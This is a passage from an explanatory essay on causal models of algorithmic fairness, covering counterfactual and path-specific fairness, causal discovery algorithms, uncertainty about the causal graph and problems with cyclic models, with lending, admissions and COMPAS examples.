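Chiappa and Isaac consider the conflict between equal error rates and calibration irrelevant, because both criteria take the influence of policing on Y as given. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of each group commits a new offence, but the police catch 90% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 36% and 20%. A tool that predicts these records perfectly makes no errors in either group when judged against them, so it satisfies both criteria. Yet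 it rates 36% of one group and 20% of the other as dangerous, and this difference comes entirely from policing. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about a city that uses arrest records to decide where to send officers.

In Chiappa and Isaac's view, the right test depends on the paths from A to Y. If all of them are fair, equal error rates or calibration may be suitable. If all are unfair, the prediction should satisfy demographic parity. If only some are fair, the analyst needs path-specific effects.

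This argument is sound, but it does not show how unfair the Florida data are. Chiappa and Isaac cite research on patrols and call their graph a possible one, but they do not estimate the strength of its arrows. The 13-point gap in recorded reoffending could come mostly from policing or mostly from differences in conduct. If it comes mostly from conduct, someone who holds courts responsible only for how they themselves treat defendants would have reason to return to the error rates.

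### When only the prediction is unfair

In the music-degree example, the examiners' bias at entry does not affect the final score, but it does affect a model's predictions of that score if the model uses only the entry score, which is a collider.

Suppose A is 1 for women and −1 for men, in equal numbers, and musical aptitude M has mean 0 and variance 1. If the entry score is X = M − 0.5A and the final score is Y = M, the best linear prediction from the entry score alone is 0.8X = 0.8M − 0.4A. This prediction is biased, since a woman's predicted score is 0.8 points lower than that of an equally talented man. If the model can also use gender, the best prediction is X + 0.5A, which equals M exactly. Along the arrows, a one-unit increase in A lowers this prediction by 0.5 through the entry score and raises it by 0.5 directly, so the total effect of gender is zero.

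Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer with the same problem. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. If the insurer sets prices by car colour alone, it overcharges people of that race. A linear model that uses both race and colour avoids this.

Adding the attribute to a predictive model works in these two cases because A does not affect the outcome, but it can backfire when A does. Suppose that, in the lending example, half of the variation in credit records within each group is random error. The best forecast of creditworthiness from the record and group membership is then 0.5X − 3A. This forecast penalises group 1 even though the record is already biased against that group, because when the record is noisy, the best forecast relies partly on the group's average. A lender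 who wants to undo the bureau's bias therefore has to correct for that path specifically, rather than give the model the attribute and train it for accuracy.

### Counterfactual fairness

Average effects can hide what happens to individuals. Kusner and colleagues point out that an average effect of zero is compatible with strong discrimination against half of the population and strong discrimination in favour of the other half. They therefore define fairness for each person. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with attribute a and data x,

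P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The part after the bar describes the person as they actually are, and the subscripts set the attribute in the real and imagined worlds. Put simply, the prediction must have the same distribution as it would have had if the person had belonged to the other group.

Any prediction that uses only variables A does not affect is counterfactually fair. In practice there may be few such variables, so the model has to extract them from the others. With the random errors restored, the lending equations are W = −10A + U_W and X = W − 4A + U_X. Then X + 14A equals U_W + U_X, which does not depend on group membership, so the rule D = 0.5(X + 14A) is counterfactually fair.

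This rule removes all three paths, including the one through creditworthiness. Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) requires only that the decision stay the same when A changes along the unfair paths. The analyst does this by correcting the variables that A affects unfairly while keeping the fair information they contain. If the biased record is unfair but the gap in creditworthiness is fair, the lender adds back 4 points rather than 14.

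| Paths called unfair | Unfair amount | Rule that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's use of A | $2,000 | D = 0.5X |
| The lender's use of A and the biased record | $4,000 | D = 0.5X + 2A |
| All three | $9,000 | D = 0.5X + 7A |

Under the last two rules, group 1 applicants get larger loans than other applicants with identical records, by $2,000 under one rule and $7,000 under the other. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that two people with the same record but different group membership are not each other's counterfactuals, since the person from group 1 has overcome more to achieve that record. But both rules use A directly, which Lam classes as disparate treatment, so a lender who adopts a counterfactually fair rule may risk a lawsuit.

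*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) turns the idea into a test for individual complaints. In its example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. A model of how gender affects pay and savings gives her a male counterpart with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The test compares the bank's decisions about women similar to her with its decisions about men similar to him. The older method compares her with men whose finances match hers, so it doesn't adjust for the effect of gender on her finances. The new method detects more cases of discrimination, including some where the bank's model is counterfactually fair. For instance, the bank may reject both a complainant and her counterpart but accept most men similar to him.

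#### What the criterion costs and what it misses

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance test scores. They assumed that race and sex affect both college grades and test scores. One of their fair models used only the part of each that race and sex do not predict, and the other inferred an unobserved "knowledge" variable. The root-mean-square error was 0.873 for a model that used all the inputs, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, respectively. They were modestly less accurate, although Kusner and colleagues note that the first-year grades used to measure accuracy may themselves be biased.

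In the lending example, an analyst could find the rule 0.5X + 7A without causal reasoning, by choosing the bonus that gives both groups the same average loan. Rosenblatt and Witter generalise from such cases in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022). Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, rejects their claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), but agrees that the two criteria coincide under strong assumptions. One is that a person's random error would be the same in either group. The lending equations assume this, because U_W and U_X stay fixed when A changes.

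Suppose instead that a person who is lucky with credit in one group might have been unlucky in the other. The rule 0.5X + 7A still gives both groups the same distribution of loans, provided the errors vary equally in each. But an applicant's loan could have been much larger or smaller in the other group, so the rule is no longer counterfactually fair. No experiment can tell these two situations apart, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. Silva's objection is right, but it also means a lender can never fully verify that a rule is counterfactually fair.

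A decision can also satisfy the criterion and still be strongly associated with race. Rho and colleagues used a search algorithm and their own assumptions to draw a graph of the COMPAS scores, with no directed path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects of race are therefore zero by construction, and the tool counts as counterfactually fair. Yet African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5 out of 10. In this graph the whole gap is a spurious effect, which Rho and colleagues estimate at 23 to 28 points. They argue that such an effect should still count as unfair when the variable under test is an algorithm's output. Clearing the tool of racial bias because of a missing arrow would be odd, since Chiappa and Isaac draw race as a cause of the arrest records that the tool uses.

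### Effects that data cannot separate

The lending table takes every coefficient as known, but in Lam's graph nobody observes creditworthiness. A lender's files would show that the average record is 14 points lower in group 1, and that the lender pays $500 a point and deducts $2,000 for group 1. These figures are enough to calculate the direct effect of −2 and the total effect of −9. They are not enough to calculate the $4,000 due to the lender's rule and the biased record together, which is the amount that matters to someone who wants equal treatment for equally creditworthy people. The 14 points might consist of a 10-point gap in creditworthiness and 4 points of bias, which gives the $4,000, or of a 4-point gap and 10 points of bias, which would give $7,000.

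Measuring every variable in the graph is not always enough to determine a path-specific effect. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, define such an effect by excluding some arrows, and derive conditions on the graph under which experiments can determine it. Experiments cannot do so if a variable on an included path also has an excluded path leading from it to the decision. This variable is called a recanting witness because it must take the value it would have with the change in A on the included path, and the value it would have without the change on the excluded path.

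*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from college admissions. In its graph, race affects a student's educational opportunities, which affect the admissions test score directly, for example through access to test coaching, and indirectly through academic preparation. The college sees only race and the score. An admissions committee might regard the path through preparation as legitimate and the direct path from opportunities to the score as illegitimate. To measure the effect of the direct path, the analyst needs the score a student would get with the test coaching that comes from the opportunities of one race and the preparation that comes from the opportunities of another.

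An extreme example shows why data may not provide this. Suppose there are two kinds of school, and half of the students of each race attend each kind. Students learn their own school's syllabus and sit their own school's version of the test. They pass only if the two match, so everyone passes. Two explanations fit all the data, including data from experiments that assign students to schools or syllabuses. In the first, race has no influence on which school anyone attends. In the second, every student would have attended the other kind of school had their race been different, with the switches in each direction balancing out. Changing race only along the path from school to test version has zero effect under the first explanation. Under the second, it gives every student the wrong version, so they all fail and the path-specific effect is minus 100 percentage points.

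Full structural equations remove the ambiguity because they specify how each individual would respond. Nilforoshan and colleagues can compute the effect in their simulated college because they wrote its equations, but an analyst of real admissions would have to assume them. The same difficulty occurs in medicine, where *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) examines a treatment that affects an intermediate variable, which affects the outcome both directly and through a second intermediate variable.

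Analysts who don't want to assume equations can report a range for an effect. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes one method for bounding path-specific effects, and Rho and colleagues developed another. The ranges are not always informative. Rho and colleagues found that the direct effect of being over 30 could be anything from a 24-percentage-point drop in the chance of a high COMPAS score to practically no change.

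### Do causal constraints help the people they protect?

Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college that knows everything it needs and adopts the best admissions policy that satisfies a causal fairness rule. They prove that, for several such rules, there is almost always another policy that everyone in a broad class of stakeholders prefers.

In their main example, a college can admit at most a fixed share of its applicants. Each stakeholder values an applicant with data x at

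u(x) = p(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0)

The number λ ≥ 0 measures how much the stakeholder cares about diversity. Stakeholders may disagree about λ, but the theorem requires them to agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy within the same budget has a higher value for every stakeholder.

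The theorem covers three rules:

- Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- Conditional principal fairness requires equal rates among applicants who are alike in whether they would graduate if admitted, whether they would graduate if rejected, and in some chosen characteristics.
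- Path-specific fairness requires that changing race along the chosen paths leaves the admission rate of similar applicants the same. Counterfactual fairness is the special case that includes every path.

For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these rules is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" here means roughly that a distribution drawn at random would have zero probability of being an exception. The theorem also assumes that stakeholders' valuations vary smoothly across applicants, without large clusters at a single value.

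The proof starts from the fact that an undominated policy must set a cutoff for each group and admit the applicants above it. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, so one group's cutoff determines the others. The budget then fixes all the cutoffs, leaving at most one candidate policy. That policy must also give the groups equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate, and a slight change in the distribution of applicants is enough to make those rates unequal.

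A second theorem shows that path-specific fairness among applicants with exactly the same data would require the simulated college to admit students by lottery. Under this rule, the highest chance of admission that any applicant has must equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been if race had been different along the chosen path. If that could be anyone in the other group, with any test score, then everyone in that group must have the same, highest chance, since an average can equal the maximum only if every value does. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the first group, so every applicant has the same chance. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, it could admit students by age but still not by test score.

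Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the results with 100,000 simulated applicants. For every rule they considered, some other policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. One of these rules was a fourth, counterfactual predictive parity, under which equal shares of the rejected applicants of each race would have graduated if admitted. A policy that is better on both counts does not always exist for this fourth rule, but they prove that one does in a common type of case where the target group has a lower average graduation rate.

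These results do not apply to every causal model. If changing race would shift everyone's test score by the same constant, a college can satisfy path-specific fairness without a lottery by using two cutoffs that differ by that constant. The lending example works this way, because correcting a record adds 4 or 14 points for everyone in group 1. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant shifts to be rare, since race is likely to affect people's scores differently. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt the linear models that make counterfactual fairness look easy to achieve.

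The stakeholders in the college example all care about graduates and diversity, and none of them objects to a procedure in itself. Someone who thinks it wrong to reject a student because of the effect of race on a test score, whatever the consequences, is not among them and might prefer the dominated policy. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against causal constraints for people who want them for their results, but a much weaker one for people who see them as a matter of individual rights.

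Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that a college should state its preferences, including any preference for diversity, and choose the policy with the best expected consequences. Choosing that policy still requires causal reasoning, but about the effects of decisions rather than of race. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts the negative results and argues that the causal impact of decisions on people's lives is the only reasonable measure of unfairness. A range of Pareto-optimal policies can achieve perfect fairness on the measure it proposes.

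Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, also apply the fairness requirement to the goal instead of the policy. They imagine an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of an employee's work and the hours worked. Employees who take parental leave work fewer hours, so the employer gains by guessing from age and gender who will take it. Since future leave has no effect on the application, every policy based on the application is counterfactually fair with respect to parental leave, including one that screens out likely parents. This is a good counterexample because the protected attribute comes after the data, so criteria based on the arrows out of it do not detect the unfairness.

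Their remedy is to have the employer maximise hours relative to the average for people who take the same amount of leave, rather than hours worked. Once the employer knows the quality of someone's work, guessing about leave brings no further benefit. Someone still has to decide that quality is a legitimate basis for hiring and that hours lost to leave are not. Jørgensen and colleagues say this requires ethical judgement, just as choosing the unfair paths does.

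*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) treats fairness as a separate aim and applies it both to decisions and to what happens to people afterwards. It looks for policies that perform well overall and cannot be made fairer in one respect without becoming less fair in the other. Fair outcomes are harder to secure than fair decisions, because a decision-maker chooses actions directly but influences outcomes only through the effects of those actions.

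## Can data show which graph is right?

The effects calculated so far all depend on a graph that someone supplied. An analyst can test it against data, because every missing arrow implies that some variables are independent once others are held fixed. Such tests rule out many graphs but seldom leave only one, and the remaining graphs can lead to different conclusions about whether there is any discrimination.

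### Different graphs, same data

Take the chain A → W → D, from group membership through creditworthiness to the loan decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two groups are equally large, that 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 are creditworthy, and that the lender approves 90% of creditworthy applicants and 20% of the rest. Approval rates are then 76% and 55%. The chain implies one independence: among equally creditworthy people, group membership and the decision are unrelated. The graphs A ← W → D and A ← W ← D imply exactly the same thing, and each can reproduce the same data, because

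p(a) · p(w | a) · p(d | w) = p(w) · p(a | w) · p(d | w) = p(d) · p(w | d) · p(a | w)

In the first graph, changing someone from group 0 to group 1 lowers their chance of a loan by 21 percentage points on average. In the other two, the change has no effect, since no arrow leaves A. More data of the same kind would not show which graph is right.

The collider A → W ← D, by contrast, implies that the two groups have equal approval rates overall, so the 21-point gap rules it out. In general, two DAGs imply the same independences if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined. Verma and Pearl characterised the classes of equivalent DAGs in the early 1990s, according to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Deciding Markov Equivalence of Directed Cyclic Graphical Models* (2013). Researchers draw a whole class as one graph,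 leaving the arrowhead off any edge whose direction the data do not settle.

Background knowledge can settle some of them. If nothing may point into A, only the first of the three graphs above remains. The same rule would identify Lam's five-variable lending graph if someone could measure creditworthiness. The data would then fix the two arrows into repayment, which is a collider, and leave four possible graphs, one for each variable that could start the chain A, W, X, D. Of these, only Lam's has no arrow into A.

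Forbidding arrows into A works less well when more pairs of variables are directly connected. If the lender also looks at group membership, each pair of A, W and D is connected, no independence remains, and all six orderings of the three variables fit the data. The rule leaves two graphs, one in which creditworthiness affects the decision and one in which the decision affects creditworthiness. To choose between them, an analyst would need to know which came first. The rule also depends on how A is defined, since it suits ancestry better than race as an interviewer records it.

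### Three ways to search

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ DAGs, too many to check one by one. Causal discovery algorithms search for the graphs that fit the data.

PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes the edge between two variables if they are independent given some set of their neighbours. Suppose PC deletes the edge between A and D, but both stay joined to W. If W was not in the set that separated them, W must be a collider, so both arrows point to it. PC orients a remaining edge only if the opposite direction would create another collider or a loop.

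FCI, short for Fast Causal Inference, uses the same kind of test but allows for hidden common causes, so it can determine less about each edge. In its output, a double-headed arrow means that neither variable causes the other, and a small circle at the end of an edge means that the data don't determine whether that end has an arrowhead.

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) scores each graph on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for extra arrows. It starts with no arrows, repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score until no addition improves it, and then removes arrows in the same way.

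These methods also assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph rather than from effects that cancel. A lender who corrects for unfairness can violate this assumption. The counterfactually fair rule D = 0.5X + 7A gives both groups the same distribution of loans by design. If the decisions also contain some random variation, PC will find A and D independent, delete the edge between them, and return A → X ← D, in which the loan decision causes the credit record. An analyst can forbid the arrow from D to X because the credit record came first, but the graph will still omit the lender's use of group membership.

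### One census, three answers

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran all three algorithms on the UCI Adult data, American census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. PC's graph had an arrow from sex to salary, as well as indirect paths through marital status, relationship, type of employer and weekly hours. GES's graph was much sparser. It also had the direct arrow from sex to salary, but no directed path from race to salary. In FCI's graph, marital status was the only one of the four attributes studied with a fully directed path to salary. The paths from race, sex and age were unresolved.

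An auditor with only the GES graph might report that race does not affect pay. Zanna and colleagues object that this turns "no path was found under this specification" into a claim about society, even though the data include no measure of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal schooling. They propose a "Causal Card" that would record the graphs considered, what they omit, and whether the finding holds across them.

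Some disagreement is expected, because FCI allows for hidden causes and the other two algorithms do not. Nobody knows the true graph of American incomes, so the disagreement also doesn't show which algorithm came closest. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) uses a case with a reference graph. In that graph, which models Alzheimer's disease, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume, with an effect of −0.572. From 100 simulated patients, PC found no path from sex to the score, which would look as if sex had no effect. GES found the true path but gave it the wrong sign and added eight others, and its estimate of the total effect was negative only because the effects along these paths partly cancelled.

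They also asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to propose graphs from the variables' names and descriptions. In 12 of 15 runs, the proposed graph led to a verdict on sex that differed from the reference. The prompting method with the most accurate graphs overall never recovered the path through brain volume. Missing that one arrow from sex barely lowers an accuracy score that counts 19 arrows equally, but it can change the verdict of a fairness audit. The model dates from 2024, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current models, but the problem with the accuracy score remains.

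### How far a verdict moves with the assumptions

An auditor can run the whole calculation on many graphs instead of choosing one. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) draw 100 random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) and run a discovery algorithm on each. They list every DAG in each resulting equivalence class and fit equations to each DAG. They then compute each person's counterfactual features and count how often a classifier's prediction flips.

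The synthetic data had a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂, from which the classifiers predicted an outcome. The table shows how a logistic regression's predictions changed when A changed from 0 to 1.

| Assumption about the graph | DAGs found | Negative predictions that became positive (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 20.5% (0 to 60.0%) |
| No arrows into A | 109 | 57.9% (50.0 to 66.7%) |
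| No arrow A → X₁ | 209 | 0.4% (0 to 6.7%) |
| No arrow A → X₂ | 100 | 18.4% (0 to 59.2%) |

The classifier and the data are the same in every row. An auditor who forbids arrows into A would judge the classifier unfair, and one who forbids A → X₁ would judge it fair, both with some confidence. The 20.5% in the first row is an average over graphs that give different results. Ruling out arrows into A cuts the number of DAGs to a third, which suggests that about two-thirds of the original DAGs had an arrow into A, and that changing A in those had little or no effect.

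For COMPAS, Valério and colleagues used the Florida court records of 6,150 black and white defendants. They trained their own classifiers to predict reoffending without race as an input. With no assumptions, the bootstrap produced 1,061 DAGs. They then placed race, age and sex before all other variables and forbade arrows among the three, which reduced the number to 352. Under this ordering, changing white defendants to black turned 26.5% of the logistic regression's predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, with an interval of 24.5 to 29.1%. For a random forest, the figure was 42.2%, with an interval about half a point wide. Both figures were higher than without the ordering. In the Adult data, a similar ordering changed an uncertain finding of no discrimination into a confident finding of discrimination against women.

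The intervals are narrow even though the data have not revealed the graph. The ordering even increased the uncertainty in the algorithm's output about which arrows lead out of race. But with no arrows into race and no hidden common causes, the total effect of race on any part of the record equals the observed gap between the groups, whatever the arrows in between. In the linear models that Valério and colleagues fit, almost every graph therefore gives a defendant the same counterfactual record. The intervals account for random variation in the sample and uncertainty about the arrows, but not for possible error in the assumption that there are no hidden common causes, on which the results mostly depend.

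Rho and colleagues analyzed the same court records without making that assumption, so their graph could treat the whole racial gap in COMPAS scores as spurious. They studied the commercial score rather than a new classifier, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But each result alone would leave a reader with a very different idea of how race is connected to a defendant's record.

### Working without the full graph

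*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) describes a way to train a model to be fair without deciding which graph is true. The method groups variables into clusters, such as all of an applicant's medical results, and looks only for arrows between clusters. This takes far fewer independence tests than looking for arrows between individual variables, so fewer errors accumulate.

The fairness criterion compares what the model would predict if everyone had one value of the protected attribute with what it would predict if everyone had another. Some features can be exempt, such as a strength test for a physically demanding job. To estimate these predictions from past data, the analyst has to adjust for the right variables, and the right ones depend on the graph. Chikahara's algorithm lists the possible adjustment sets, at least one of which is valid for the true cluster graph, and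 the training procedure minimises

average prediction error + λ · (largest unfairness under any of the sets)

where λ sets how much fairness matters relative to accuracy. In the three-variable loan example, the unfairness of the lender's rule would be 21 points with no adjustment and zero after adjusting for creditworthiness. The penalty would use the 21.

On German credit data, the method reduced measured unfairness from 0.173 for an unconstrained model to 0.065, with almost no loss in accuracy. On the Adult data, its unfairness was 0.014, compared with 0.018 for a model that ignored the protected attributes, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. Chikahara had to measure unfairness on these real datasets with graphs that earlier researchers had drawn, so the test also depends on having the right graph. The method's guarantee assumes that there are no hidden common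 causes and no loops between variables or between clusters. The cautious penalty protects against choosing the wrong graph only if the true graph is on the list.

Someone auditing an existing tool can report a range of effects instead. Rho and colleagues start with FCI and discard the graphs that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining graph, they sample many complete causal models that fit the data, compute the effect in each, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. A hidden cause could take any form, but they prove that one with a limited number of values can always replace it without changing the data or the effect in question. For four yes-or-no variables with shared hidden causes, 17 values are enough.

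In the COMPAS data, the interval for the indirect effect of being male ran from a 6-point decrease in the chance of a high score to a 17-point increase. The interval for the spurious effect of age was 42 points wide. These results leave much uncertain, which a single estimate would have hidden. The intervals may still be too narrow because they don't include uncertainty about the graph. Background knowledge left Rho and colleagues with one graph for each attribute, and they expect wider intervals where several graphs remain.

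### What happens when the true process has a loop

The PC and GES algorithms assume that the graph has no loops, so they cannot produce a graph that contains one. If the process that generated the data has a loop, someone relying on their output may wrongly accuse a lender of discrimination.

Suppose a lender ignores group membership A and sets the loan D from the credit record X by D = 0.5X + U_D, while larger loans also improve the record, so that X = −4A + 0.5D + U_X. Suppose also that both adjust quickly, so the data show only values that satisfy both equations, and that U_D and U_X are independent with variance 1. The best linear prediction of the loan from the record and group membership is then 0.8X + 1.6A. With loans in thousands of dollars, the lender appears to give members of group 1 $1,600 more than others with the same record. Each pair of variables is dependent, whether or not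 one conditions on the third, so PC connects all three and leaves every edge undirected. Once the analyst forbids arrows into A, the graph contains A → D, which lawyers would call disparate treatment.

Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, show that the error is largely in how the graph is read. They prove that FCI's output remains correct for a broad class of cyclic processes, provided the equations have a unique solution and a suitable version of faithfulness holds, and they extend the result to PC and other methods based on independence tests. In the output, every pair of variables in a loop is joined by an edge with no direction marked, and an outside cause of one of them is joined to all of them. An arrow in such a graph means only that one variable causes another, directly or indirectly. That is true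 of A and D here, since group membership affects loans through the record.

However, a group of variables with no loop can produce the same fully joined pattern, so the output can rule out some loops but can't confirm one. Fairness methods also tend to discard this possible sign of a loop. Valério and colleagues turn every undirected edge into a list of DAGs, none of which can be the true graph if there is a loop. Nagesh and colleagues deleted edges from PC's output until no cycle remained, and their program gave a lower score to any graph from the language model that contained one.

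### What cyclic methods need

*A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs* (Richardson, 2013), which dates from 1996, gives an algorithm that can sometimes establish a loop from independences alone. Each side of the loop must have its own outside cause. Suppose clerical errors at the credit bureau directly affect only the record, the bank's borrowing costs directly affect only its loans, and records and loans affect each other. Errors and borrowing costs are independent, both overall and among people with the same record and the same loan. No DAG that connects the four variables in this way has both independences, because conditioning on a collider would link the two causes. The algorithm can therefore infer that records and loans cause each other.

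Detecting a loop this way requires data on both outside causes, no hidden variables, and faithfulness. It also relies on the ordinary rules for reading independence off a graph, which hold for linear loops but can fail for nonlinear ones, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains. In a nonlinear loop, the second independence generally disappears, along with the evidence for the loop.

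Other methods learn more from the data by assuming that relationships are linear and that the random errors do not follow a bell curve. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (2012) applied this approach to graphs with loops. It still leaves a set of candidate graphs, but Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles*, show that these differ only inside their loops. The candidates therefore share an acyclic summary that treats each loop as a single unit. This summary would show that group membership affects the lending system as a whole, but not whether it does so through the bureau or the lender. Jin, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders*, prove that a unique graph can be recovered even with hidden common causes, under conditions they describe as mild.

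Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012) proves that experiments identify a linear cyclic model, even one with hidden causes, if for every ordered pair of variables at least one experiment sets the first and observes the second without setting it. If this condition fails, there are always two different models that would produce the same results in those experiments. Four well-chosen experiments can meet the condition for six variables, more than Lam's graph contains.

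One of the experiments would have to set the protected attribute, but nobody can assign people to a race. The loop between loans and credit records is easier to test. A lender can approve some applicants at random and follow their later credit records, and a credit bureau can withhold certain entries at random and see how lenders respond. Together, these experiments test both directions of influence without setting the protected attribute.

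## Why may the graph contain no loops?

A lender and a credit bureau could show by experiment that loans and credit records affect each other. A causal Bayesian network with one node for loans and one for records could not represent that finding, because causal Bayesian networks are acyclic by definition.

Unlike causal Bayesian networks, structural causal models can contain loops, because their definition allows two variables to appear in each other's equations. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) places causal Bayesian networks within the class of acyclic structural causal models, which is only part of the class of all structural causal models. Fairness researchers who use these models therefore have to add acyclicity as an assumption. Kusner and colleagues wrote that the graph was "here assumed to be" a DAG. Alvarez and Ruggieri also assume there are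 no feedback loops, but note that this only simplifies the generation of counterfactuals and is not necessary for it.

### Probabilities that do not add up

In a DAG, an analyst can choose the probabilities for each variable given its parents without checking them against the others, and their product will always be a proper joint distribution. For the chain A → X → D, the product is p(a) · p(x | a) · p(d | x). The decision D appears only in the last factor, so summing over its values turns that factor into 1. X then appears only in p(x | a), which also sums to 1, as does the remaining factor p(a). The same steps work for any DAG because it always has a variable with no children to sum over first, which a loop lacks.

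In this example with invented numbers, a credit record X is either good or poor, and the lender approves 90% of people with good records and 10% of people with poor ones. The lender's decision D also affects the record. If the credit bureau rewards borrowing, 90% of people with loans and 10% of people without loans have good records. If it penalises borrowing, the figures are 10% and 90%. The table shows the product of p(x | d) and p(d | x) in each case.

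| Record and decision | Bureau rewards borrowing | Bureau penalises borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Good, approved | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Good, refused | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Poor, approved | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Poor, refused | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Total | 1.64 | 0.36 |

Neither column adds up to 1. When the bureau rewards borrowing, there is a joint distribution with the right conditional probabilities: 45% of people have a good record and a loan, 45% have a poor record and no loan, and 5% fall into each of the other two categories. But the product formula doesn't give this distribution. Dividing each entry by 1.64 makes the column add up to 1, but the lender would then approve about 99% of people with good records instead of 90%.

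When the bureau penalises borrowing, no joint distribution fits both the approval odds and the bureau's behaviour. The odds of approval are 9 to 1 for people with good records and 1 to 9 for people with poor ones, so the ratio of these odds is 81. In any joint distribution, this ratio must equal the odds of a good record among people with loans divided by the same odds among people without loans, but the bureau's behaviour makes the second ratio 1/81.

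A real lender and bureau could still behave this way by taking turns. Just after the lender acts, 90% of people would have either a good record and a loan or a poor record and no loan, but just after the bureau acts, only 10% would. The contradiction arises because the graph uses one variable for both the record the lender reads and the record the loan later changes.

### Equations with many solutions, or none

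Equations can fail in the same two ways. Suppose the lender approves exactly those people who have good records, and people have good records exactly when they have loans. Let X be 1 for a good record and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise. The equations are then D = X and X = D. For each person, both variables can be 0 or both can be 1, and the model doesn't determine which. The equations would hold even if everyone in group 0 had a loan and nobody in group 1 did. That would be an approval gap of 100 percentage points, although group membership appears in neither equation.

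If loans ruin credit records instead, the equations become D = X and X = 1 − D. No yes-or-no values satisfy both.

With numerical variables, a loop can have exactly one solution. Take

x = by + u,  y = cx + v

where u and v are unobserved factors. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = bcx + bv + u, so

x = (u + bv) / (1 − bc),  y = (v + cu) / (1 − bc)

This works unless bc = 1, in which case the equations have infinitely many solutions if u + bv is zero and none otherwise. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) give the general condition for linear models in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*. There is a unique solution exactly when I − B has an inverse, where B is the matrix of coefficients and I is the identity matrix.

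The condition bc ≠ 1 does not rescue the method of adding up effects along paths. Consider again the lender who ignores group membership and sets the loan at D = 0.5X + U_D, while larger loans improve the record, so that X = −4A + 0.5D + U_X. The path A → X → D lowers the loans of group 1 by 4 × 0.5, or $2,000. But a smaller loan also worsens the record, which lowers the loan by another $500, then by another $125, and so on. The total is

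−2 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + ...) = −2 / (1 − 0.25) = −2.67

or about $2,670. In a DAG the sum always ends, because no directed path visits the same node twice. In a loop it is the infinite series 1 + bc + (bc)² + ..., which equals 1 / (1 − bc) only when bc lies between −1 and 1.

Outside that range the equations may still have a solution, but it can be misleading. If b = 2 and c = 1, then x = −(u + 2v), so raising u by one lowers x by one, even though every coefficient in the equations is positive. The series 1 + 2 + 4 + ... grows without limit. If x and y adjusted to each other step by step, they would move away from the solution, so the solution would be a poor forecast of a person's credit record.

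### What the ban secures

Tang and colleagues list several convenient properties of acyclic models that cyclic ones generally lack, and all of them matter for measuring discrimination. An acyclic model has one probability distribution, and it remains valid after an intervention or after the analyst drops some of its variables. The standard rules for reading independence off a graph also apply to it.

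#### One answer, computed in order

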